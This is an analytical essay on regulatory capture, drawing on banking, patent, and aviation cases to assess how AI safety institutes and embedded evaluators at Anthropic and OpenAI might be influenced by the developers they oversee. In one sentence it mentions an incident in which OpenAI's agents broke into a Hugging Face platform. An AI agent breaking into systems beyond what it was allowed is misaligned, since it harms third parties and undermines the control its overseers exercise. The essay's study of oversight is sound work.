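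Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part of his work was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology," in which officials simply act on their view of the world. He separates the two by how officials came to hold that view. It is ideology or ordinary persuasion if they favor free markets because they have studied the evidence, and cultural capture if they do so partly because the cleverest and most agreeable people they meet favor free markets.

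In practice, an official usually has both kinds of reason for a belief, and either might have been enough alone. Social influence also works best for ideas that already have respectable arguments behind them. Researchers can separate motives in a laboratory, but Kwak doubts that anyone could do this for real policy decisions. He concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, but he still thinks cultural capture is worth guarding against because rules against bribery do nothing to stop it.

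Kwak's other 2014 essay, *Incentives and Ideology*, gives more weight to a rival explanation. Financial deregulation was the open policy of several presidents. The 1999 act that let commercial and investment banks combine passed the Senate by 90 votes to 8. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed and didn't have to take orders from anyone, believed in light regulation as firmly as the politicians did. Regulators' contact with banks can't be the whole reason they held such a widespread belief. Likewise, if an AI institute's staff and its ministers both come to value competitiveness, they may all have absorbed that view from the politics of the time.

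Even a disaster may not settle whether an industry has captured its regulator. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, thinks the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests a clear case of capture, since the industry had considerable influence over an agency that failed abjectly to protect the public. But Carrigan's study of the same agency traced part of its pro-industry slant to voters and legislators.

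### The case for close contact

Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that scholars call much the same relationship between regulators and industry "capture" when they dislike the results and "collaboration" when they approve, and that the two otherwise differ only in degree. Her best example is aviation. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run programs that waive most penalties for airlines and staff who report safety problems. A cynic would say this is exactly what the airlines wanted. One scholar estimated that the programs had produced about 900,000 reports, and government auditors said there was no other way to get such information. Fatal accidents have become far rarer since the 1960s, though Reiss doesn't credit the programs with this because many other things changed too.

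The FAA's closeness to Southwest Airlines turned out much worse. An inspector apparently warned of cracks in the airline's planes as early as 2003, but a supervisor on good terms with Southwest's managers did nothing. FAA staff let the airline fly planes that violated a safety directive and told it about inspections in advance. Officials were friendly with the industry in both cases, but the reporting programs traded leniency for information on terms the FAA had set openly, while the favors to Southwest were private and brought the public nothing. A developer might likewise tell a friendly AI institute about a failed test that it would hide from a hostile one, but the public would benefit only if the institute acted on it.

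In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg object that most studies of capture treat expertise as neutral knowledge that forms outside politics. They use the standards that protect the American power grid from cyberattack to argue that expertise forms within political processes and carries values with it. The same would be true of tests for dangerous AI abilities, which developers and institutes have had to invent. For instance, someone has to make a technical and political judgment about whether a model's help with a biological weapon counts as dangerous only if it exceeds what a web search would provide.

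If Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg are right, cognitive capture is harder to prove, because there may be no expert opinion free of industry influence to compare officials' views with. But their argument also gives outsiders a good reason to ask who was present when an institute and a developer designed a test.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

Agreement with a developer is weak evidence of capture, because independent officials will often agree with developers too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks an institute's officials are equally likely to be captured or independent. Captured officials would agree with a developer on 90% of questions and independent ones on 80%. Seeing the officials agree on one question then raises the probability of capture from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Suppose instead that the observer sees them accept a claim for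 which the developer has offered almost no evidence. If captured officials would do this 60% of the time and independent ones 20%, the probability rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The observer should therefore look for behavior that independent officials would seldom show.

One sign of cognitive capture is a change in officials' views after they start working with a company. Learning also changes views, so the pattern of the change matters. A tester who has learned from six months with a developer's engineers should worry less about some risks and more about others, and be able to point to the evidence. A tester who has absorbed the company's outlook would move toward the company's position on nearly everything, including questions on which engineers have no special knowledge, such as whether governments should license AI models. An institute could record its staff's views when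 they join and every year afterward, then compare those who work closely with developers with those who don't. Surveys of Dutch financial supervisors have measured how strongly they identify with the financial industry, while interviews with AI policy experts mostly record opinions at one point in time. Yearly records would still miss recruits who brought a developer's outlook with them, so the institute would also need to compare recruits from industry with recruits from elsewhere.

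Another sign of capture is that officials defer to the industry on weak evidence. Researchers could test for this by showing officials the same weak argument, attributed in some cases to a leading developer and in others to an obscure university group. If officials rated it higher under the developer's name, status would be a likely reason, though a good reputation can also be a fair guide to reliability. How officials respond to unwelcome evidence is just as informative. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, strongly criticized him, and policy did not change. The Fed may have found his argument weak, as it must find many warnings. It would be stronger evidence of capture if officials repeatedly rejected such warnings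 while accepting equally weak reassurances from banks.

A third sign is a pattern of blind spots that match the industry's interest. Every institute misses things, but honest oversights should not consistently favor developers. Suppose an institute carefully tested whether models could help with biological weapons, which developers already test for, but never asked whether developers leave enough time before a release to fix the problems found. A series of such gaps, each sparing developers expense, would be suspicious, although cost, difficulty or orders from above could explain some of them. Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" would narrow the American center's work whatever its staff believed, so gaps in work that staff chose themselves are the best evidence. A second institute could help to find these gaps, though it might well miss the same things if both hired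 from the same few companies. Buiter once criticized the United States for having so many overlapping bank regulators, but told the Atlanta Fed that he had come to value the overlap because at least one regulator was likely to notice what the others missed.

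## What surveys, experiments and career data show about regulators hired from industry

Critics worry that people who join AI institutes from developers bring the companies' outlook with them, and that officials who hope to join a developer go easy on it. Researchers have studied both effects in older areas of regulation, mainly banking, patents, securities and nursing homes, where there are far more officials and decisions to compare. The two are hard to separate because people who come from an industry often go back to it.

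### Attitudes among inspectors and supervisors

Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) used data from Australian nursing home inspectors and found three distinct attitudes that people might call capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the particular problems homes had in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness about enforcement.

Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Inspectors who hoped to work in the industry identified and sympathized with it more, but those who had previously worked in it did not. The lack of a difference for past jobs counts against the simplest version of the cultural theory, in which recruits carry their old employer's outlook into government. The difference for future jobs doesn't show that hoping for an industry job changed anyone's views, since inspectors who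 already liked the industry would be more likely to want to work in it.

The inspectors' attitudes, career histories and career plans explained little about how toughly they enforced the standards in the homes. This seriously weakens any attempt to infer capture from a survey of opinions.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. An agency can therefore become softer without anyone in it changing their mind, and to an outsider this would look much like the "osmosis" that Buiter described at the Fed. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on an official's situation and is not a lasting trait acquired in past jobs. They opposed blanket limits on hiring from the industry or on officials leaving to work in it.

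Veltrop and de Haan (2014), two researchers at the Dutch central bank, tested the cultural theory more directly in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* by surveying supervisors at the bank and at the Dutch authority for financial conduct. About half of Dutch financial supervisors came from the industry, and the 254 in the sample had worked in it for an average of 4.9 years. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult." The average score for identification with the sector was 3.2, below the midpoint of 4, so the typical supervisor did not feel part of the industry.

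Supervisors who had spent longer in finance identified with it more, by 0.18 standard deviations for each additional 6.4 years (one standard deviation). Each standard deviation of identification was associated with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in job performance. Multiplied together, these figures imply that an additional 6.4 years in finance was associated, through identification, with a fall in performance of about 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.02 points on the seven-point scale. The link is statistically significant, but a long career in finance made almost no difference to the average supervisor's performance by this route.

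Identifying with finance was linked to worse performance mainly among supervisors with a weak professional identity, which Veltrop and de Haan measured with statements such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am." Their coefficients imply that when professional identity was one standard deviation below average, each standard deviation of identification with finance was associated with performance about 0.37 standard deviations lower. When professional identity was one standard deviation above average, the difference was only 0.03, which is effectively zero. Supervisors who identified with their profession also tended to identify more with finance, so a strong professional identity seems to have made the attachment to finance harmless without removing it.

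The performance measure is the study's main weakness. The survey was anonymous, so Veltrop and de Haan could not match answers to personnel files. Instead, they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them, and the average answer was 6.1 out of 7. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with the formal evaluations that supervisors reported. They also don't measure leniency, although the paper describes its results in those terms. A supervisor could be soft on banks and still please a boss who was equally soft. Identification with finance had almost no correlation with performance on its own (−0.05), and the negative effect appears in a regression that also controls for professional identity.

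Veltrop and de Haan doubt that waiting periods between a job in finance and one in supervision would help, because supervisors' identification with finance did not fade with years in the agency. In their regression, it was slightly stronger among longer-serving supervisors. But they surveyed supervisors only once, so the pattern could reflect either growing sympathy for banks or the early departure of people who disliked them.

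A later journal version by Veltrop and colleagues addresses the most important of these problems. It combines a survey of supervisors at two Dutch agencies with an experiment, and it measures leniency. Supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Past work in finance led to leniency indirectly, through identification, and this path was again weaker for supervisors with a strong professional identity. This is the best direct support from working regulators for Kwak's account of group identity. The evidence is weakest on the effect of past jobs, because researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in banking, and those who chose banking may have been sympathetic to it from the start.

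### Bankers on the boards of bank supervisors

Regulators' decisions are a more rigorous test than their attitudes. Veltrop and de Haan cite a 1986 study by J. E. Cohen of decisions between 1955 and 1974 at the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting and telephone regulator. Commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more than other commissioners did, throughout their time in office. But a president who wants a commission friendly to the industry may pick commissioners who have worked in it, in which case their votes would reflect the president's wishes as much as their own backgrounds.

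The largest study of bankers who become supervisors found much less. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, collected the CVs of 185 executives who sat on the boards of 13 national authorities between 2002 and 2019. Nearly 40% had worked in finance and about a quarter had been managers there. Colonnello and colleagues then examined how the share prices of 42 listed banks moved when an authority announced a new executive. If investors expected a former banker to be lenient, shares of banks under that authority should have risen.

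Across 52 announcements involving people with a finance background, the banks' shares moved by an average of about −0.01% on the day, after allowing for the general market. But in 19 appointments the new executive had once worked for one of the listed banks, and that bank's shares gained an average of about 0.5% on the day and 0.8% over two days. The gain disappeared within a week. Competing banks in the same country lost value around the announcement. If investors had expected only more expert supervision, the former employer would probably not have gained while its rivals lost. Colonnello and colleagues therefore think investors expected the new executive to favor the old employer.

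The sample is small, and share prices reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what the supervisors did. For evidence closer to supervisors' conduct, Colonnello and colleagues checked whether banks held less capital or grew faster when more of their supervisors came from finance. They found no robust relationship with either, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a relationship. The effects of expertise and bias could also have canceled each other out.

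In a 2022 draft, Colonnello and colleagues reported that banks under boards with more former finance professionals had less capital and grew faster, "pointing to a more lenient supervisory style." In the 2026 version, they keep only a weak link between lower capital and the share of former finance managers. Citing the draft as proof that bankers make soft supervisors therefore relies on a result they no longer claim.

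Of these executives, 41 had a finance background, joined a board during the period and left by 2019. Of those 41, 23 went on to private finance, though only one returned to the same bank. If former bankers are more lenient, the reason could be old loyalties or hopes for the next job.

### Favors for a future employer, or investment in skill

The prospect of an industry job can make regulators more lenient or stricter. Researchers use the term "quid pro quo" for cases where officials do favors for the companies they want to join. A rival explanation is that officials build skills employers will pay for, such as detailed knowledge of the rules and a record of winning hard cases, so enforcement stays normal or becomes tougher.

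Patents provide the best evidence for favors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked 1.02 million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later employers. Examiners at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office have great discretion because their supervisors approve most decisions with little checking. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors. Every letter between the office and a law firm prominently displays the names of both the firm and the examiner.

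Patent examiners approved between 12.6% and 17.6% more applications from firms that later hired them. The lower figure, equal to about 8.5 percentage points, comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for how generous each examiner was overall and how well each firm usually did. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not pick easy ones from a favorite firm.

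Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the examiner's decision with a simple equation:

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

*y* is how much patent protection the examiner grants a firm, and *x* is how much the examiner wants to work there. The other two terms represent the protection the examiner believes the firm deserves. Capture, in this sense, means that *θ* is greater than zero, so that wanting the job itself produces special treatment. Capture is hard to detect because *η* can rise along with *x*. An examiner who thinks highly of a firm's work may approve more of its applications and later apply for a job there, without intending the approvals as a favor.

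They used several checks to separate the two. Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did, by 5 percentage points in the strictest comparison. These firms were plausible employers for someone who wanted to live there. The favoritism was greater in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and smaller in recessions. Examiners who later left for law firms were also generous to firms near the universities they had attended, and those universities predicted where they later worked. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern, so nostalgia for a college town is an unlikely explanation.

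Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations than others. If examiners had favored these applications because they were better, later inventors should have cited them at least as often.

Tabakovic and Wollmann don't suggest that examiners and firms made deals. A tacit understanding, or a social norm against annoying people one may soon work with, would produce the same data. They also don't recommend banning such moves, because a ban could deter talented people from becoming examiners and remove a reason to work hard. The study is less informative about cognitive capture. An examiner's sincere belief that a firm deserves more is close to what Buiter and Kwak had in mind, but the study's tests aim to remove such beliefs as a source of error. Most examiners also join straight from university, so the results concern people moving into the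 private sector and have little bearing on regulators hired from it.

The evidence for skill-building comes from lawyers and bank regulators. deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary, law firms that defended companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors. Such firms have good reason to want a lawyer who knows how to build a strong case. But the finding links a lawyer's overall toughness to a later job at a defense firm. A lawyer could still have eased off in the few cases that a future employer was defending.

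Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which is also when knowledge of the rules should be worth most to a bank. If banks were rewarding favors, regulators should have left mostly when enforcement was lax. More people also entered regulation when enforcement was intense, and that increase was larger. Lucca and colleagues took this as evidence against quid pro quo and for what they call "regulatory schooling," in which banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules. They also found that regulators, especially the better educated, were staying for shorter periods, so agencies have trouble keeping skilled people even if the schooling explanation is right.

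Before this, the debate had relied mostly on anecdotes, as the researchers noted on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2015). But their data cover job changes, not how regulators treated particular banks. A state with many failing banks might see more enforcement and more job changes for reasons unrelated to schooling. An official could also be lenient to one bank in a year when enforcement was strict overall. The economist John Cochrane (2014) welcomed the paper as a first step and noted the researchers' caution.

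The patent and SEC findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same official treated different firms, while the other two studies compared officials, states or periods. A prosecutor could be tough on most defendants and still be lenient with a prospective employer. Credit rating analysts, who work for private companies, seem to behave roughly this way. In research that Tabakovic and Wollmann review, Elisabeth Kempf found that analysts gave somewhat higher ratings to firms they later joined, although those analysts were more accurate overall.

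What an employer sells also matters. A patent firm benefits immediately when examiners are generous in approving applications. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC gets its work from the cases the SEC brings, so it loses nothing if the SEC is strict. Based on this difference, Zheng suggests a third possible explanation in *The revolving door*, for others to test. Officials who plan to sell their expertise may try to enlarge the market for it by bringing more cases, seeking higher penalties or preferring vague and complicated rules that companies need help to follow. This would fit the SEC results as well as skill-building does, but it is less flattering to the officials.

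Shive and Forster found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2016) that American financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day the firms announced they were hiring a former regulator. Investors may have valued the person's expertise or expected favors from the agency, and the share prices don't show which. According to the 2022 draft by Colonnello and colleagues, Shive and Forster also found that banks whose chief executives had once been supervisors adopted safer policies, which is easier to explain by expertise than by favors.

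Findings differ between agencies, and even between ranks within the same agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) contrasts the patent results with work by Randall and Thomas, who argue that the revolving door may expose the heads of SEC divisions to cultural bias. Among lower-ranking SEC lawyers, those who later became defense lawyers had prosecuted more harshly. An average across all these studies would therefore be a poor guide to an AI institute, which has to be compared with each agency on the features that produced that agency's result.

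### What carries over to AI institutes

The patent study is the most convincing of these studies, but it may be the least applicable to AI. A patent examiner's approval gives a firm's client a legal right that can be very valuable. Testers at the American and British institutes cannot grant anything comparable. The European AI Office is a closer match because its staff help decide on fines and recalls.

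Favoritism is harder to detect among AI testers than among patent examiners because there are so few developers. At least 22 law firms hired eight or more patent examiners each, and thousands of applications came from firms that an examiner had no prospect of joining. Researchers could use those applications as a baseline. An AI tester who would gladly work for any of the leading developers has a reason to be lenient with all of them, which leaves researchers no firm for comparison. A tester who favored the whole industry would look the same as one who was naturally lenient or sincerely believed the models were safe.

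In the patent study, examiners favored future employers most when those employers were hiring. If the same holds for AI, the risk of favoritism is greatest while developers are expanding and competing for people who can test models.

Skill-building could also work differently at a voluntary institute. Banks pay for knowledge of the rules because regulators enforce them, whereas a voluntary institute creates little need for compliance experts and so can't raise the value of its staff by enforcing more. But a tester could still advance a career by finding real flaws, as the SEC lawyers apparently did by being tough. Zheng's third reading also applies, since a tester who planned to join a private testing company might favor standards so complicated that every developer would have to hire such a company.

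The findings on identification with an industry depend less on legal powers, because an official can come to think of a developer as "we" without being able to fine it. The Dutch results suggest that such identification will be somewhat more common among institutes' recruits from industry, but that most of them will not be partisans of their old employers. How far it would affect their work is uncertain. The Australian inspectors' attitudes had little effect on enforcement, perhaps because they had written standards for what to look for. AI testers have fewer settled standards, so more depends on their personal judgment. But several people usually contribute to an institute's report, and colleagues from different backgrounds could correct one another.

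Colonnello and colleagues' results suggest that a link to one company may matter more than a background in the industry. An institute could respond by barring recruits from working on their former employer's models. With so few developers, this would leave fewer skilled testers for each company's models. If four of an institute's ten best testers had come from the same company, only the other six could test that company's models. The rule would also not address loyalty to the industry as a whole, and it could introduce a new bias if recruits were harder on their old employer's rivals.

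Professional identity looks like the cheaper safeguard, and Veltrop and de Haan recommend building it through introductory courses, later training and professional associations. But the Dutch questionnaire asked about ties to other supervisors, who all worked on the public side. AI testers may instead identify with AI safety researchers, many of whom work for developers, and strengthening that bond could bring testers closer to the companies. To get the protection the Dutch supervisors seem to have had, institutes would need to build an identity around testing on the public's behalf, perhaps through a professional body that included their counterparts in other countries. Nobody has shown that training can create such an identity, or that it would protect people who were not already independent-minded.

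Measuring any of these effects at an institute would take many judgments. Suppose that recruits from industry would call a worrying test result "serious" 50% of the time and other staff 60% of the time, a gap slightly larger than the strictest estimate for patent examiners. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need nearly 400 independent judgments from each group. An institute that examines a few dozen models a year could not get that many from its reports alone. It could come closer by having staff from different backgrounds grade the same invented test results. Showing the company names to only a random half of the staff would help test whether recruits go easier on a former employer.

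## What inquiries found when overseers worked inside the firms they oversaw

Career data can show whether officials with certain backgrounds decide cases differently, but not how this comes about. Official inquiries sometimes can show how, because investigators read internal emails and question staff. Unusually full records exist for American bank examiners assigned full-time to a single large bank, and for Boeing employees who certified the company's aircraft on the US government's behalf. AI developers have recently begun hosting outside evaluators and have cited the bank examiners as a precedent.

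### Examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis.

Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks. They got much of their information from bank staff and worried that the banks would be less open if pressed, although the Fed had a legal right to see whatever it asked for. Inside the Fed, people sought consensus before acting. Colleagues and superiors could each soften an examiner's finding, staff learned not to stray far from their bosses' views, and nobody felt personally responsible for the outcome.

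One employee told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim later told the news organization ProPublica that senior Fed officials had asked him to delete the remark and that he had refused. The remark is one person's impression, but three weeks is too short for the slow osmosis Buiter described, which suggests newcomers picked up deference from their own colleagues as much as from bankers.

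Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the prevailing view. The New York Fed was already expanding its supervision staff by 18.2%, according to the *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009). The reviewers wrote that many of the recruits had valuable industry experience but could take time to develop "a supervisory perspective." They treated the bankers' outlook as temporary, but Veltrop and de Haan's later Dutch survey did not find that it faded.

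Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of its new specialists and was assigned to its team at Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, parts of which ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* made public in September 2014. In some, examiners discussed a deal in which Goldman would temporarily hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, helping it meet a capital requirement. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team, called the deal "legal but shady." An early version of its terms had called for the Fed's non-objection. Silva asked Goldman about this only mildly, well into a long meeting, and afterward a colleague worried about discouraging Goldman from disclosing such deals.

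Silva had doubts about the deal, so a shared outlook doesn't explain his team's caution very well. The team's reliance on Goldman for information explains it better.

Segarra said the Fed fired her for refusing to withdraw a finding that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed said it dismissed her for her performance, and it "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 because the guidance at issue was not the kind of law or regulation the whistleblower statute covered, which left the factual dispute unresolved. The recordings are still the best available evidence of what examiners said on ordinary working days, but they come from one team and from an employee in a dispute with her bosses.

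At a Senate hearing that November, Dudley compared a supervisor to a fire warden, not a policeman on the beat. A fire warden needs the cooperation of the people in the building, so has a reason other than capture to stay on good terms with them. Senators who wanted supervisors to act like policemen saw that closeness as the problem.

### Rotation and other remedies

The Fed moved the final say over the largest banks from New York to a committee run from Washington, so that people who did not meet the bankers every day would make the main decisions. Regulators also rotate examiners, commonly after about five years at one bank, so that they don't become too friendly with its staff or too set in their habits.

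Staff changes can weaken oversight, as the "London Whale" affair of 2012 showed. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades by one of its units. The Fed's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York examiners had noticed risks in the unit years earlier and had planned to examine it, but never did. The team had also lost much of its knowledge of the unit in a 2011 reorganization. Regular rotation can cause the same loss unless examiners leave good records for their successors. In *Large Bank Supervision: OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture* (2019), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, called for better record-keeping at another bank regulator, among other changes.

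The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the mortgage lender Washington Mutual, whose fees supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. Senate investigators reported in 2011 that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, yet the agency did little to make the bank fix them. Rotation and records would have helped little, because the examiners knew enough and reported what they found. The weakness lay with their superiors, who had a budget to protect, which is consistent with Stigler's theory.

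The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 points to a third cause. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times the number at similar banks. Staff told Barr's reviewers that in the preceding years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr blamed a change in policy under his predecessor, the Trump appointee Randal Quarles, but Quarles disputed this. If Barr was right, examiners can become as hesitant as those Beim described because the political appointees in charge want them to be. An inquiry that looked only at the examiners' behavior could easily mistake this for capture by the banks.

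### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees certify on its behalf that aircraft meet its rules. By the time it developed the 737 MAX, Boeing itself selected and managed these "authorized representatives." They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

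Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, bad sensor data led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by a House committee's Democratic staff, is the fullest published account of how the FAA approved the plane. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. At least four authorized representatives, Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, knew of this, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

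An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 people to oversee about 1,500 representatives.

Much of this is better described as concealment than as capture, because officials can't excuse a danger they don't know about. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor, for example on how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. Those managers knew about the objections, so their decisions are much better evidence of capture, though a manager can have good reasons to overrule an engineer.

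Experts disagreed about whether delegation itself was to blame. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA would not have been more rigorous had it certified the MAX itself. The FAA's own guidance gave this conclusion some support, because it let manufacturers assume that pilots would react to such a fault within a few seconds. House investigators replied, in effect, that Boeing had evidence against the assumption and that its representatives were best placed to pass it on.

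Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Under the new law, the FAA approves individual representatives and gives them advisers within the agency. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers who interfere with a representative face penalties. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing, which still employed the representatives, had made retaliation against them harder but that it was still possible, notably through pay and furlough rankings.

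### What a record of failures leaves out

All these inquiries began because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often close working relations do no harm. If, to use invented numbers, 90 out of 100 supervisory teams were on friendly terms with their firms and friendliness made no difference to safety, about nine in ten failures would still happen under friendly teams, and most inquiries would find a close relationship. The FAA's voluntary safety reporting programs, which Reiss praises, also depend on trust between regulator and industry, but any accidents they prevent do not lead to congressional inquiries.

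Investigators also know the outcome. A softened memo looks damning after a crash, but officials may have softened hundreds of others that had overstated the problem. The inquiries are therefore best read as evidence of how dependence works, not of how likely it is to cause harm at an AI institute or anywhere else.

### Private evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who sit among a bank's employees, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive such access. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four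 assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Like bank examiners, these private organizations work inside the companies they assess, but they have no legal powers over the companies, which host them by choice.

The argument for placing overseers inside firms is that they get better information there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some problems arise too early in development for tests of a finished model to catch. Its examples include the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

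Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Redactions can matter a great deal even when the developer has no veto. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. This may be a sound safety reason, but a company would also want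 to withhold such information for commercial reasons. METR could tell readers that important evidence was missing, so readers know to be cautious but can't check METR's reasoning.

OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. Transluce is to spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff involved and decides on requests for more access. It also sees the report in advance and may ask for redactions. Transluce controls the rest of the text but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

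Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. They can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them only if the company formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than oversight. He welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

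These AI evaluators have an advantage over bank examiners because they can publish their work. Examination reports on banks are confidential by law, and outsiders learned of the habits at the New York Fed only through an inquiry and a leak. METR has been open about its own dependence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that its work relied on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected its choices, though it stood by its conclusions. It let companies withdraw without public notice, set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

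Silva's team had worried about much the same thing at Goldman, but the Fed, unlike METR, could have demanded the information. METR is therefore under more pressure to keep a company's goodwill, whatever its staff think of the company. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there, and that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that accountants must meet.

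METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from AI that automates research, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the claim because of other evidence. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A thoroughly captured evaluator would be unlikely to write either review. METR accepted the company's central conclusion in both, but an honest evaluator would have done the same if the risk really was low.

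Financial dependence on the companies being overseen is a smaller worry at METR than it was at the Office of Thrift Supervision. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot. Other arrangements could be closer to ordinary commercial relationships. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see or report.

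*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara et al., 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and terms agreed in advance that protect evaluators' access and independence. Pilots of six weeks or four months give evaluators less time to grow close to their hosts, but also less time to learn where the problems are. An evaluator who hopes for a second, longer stay also has a reason to be agreeable during the first.

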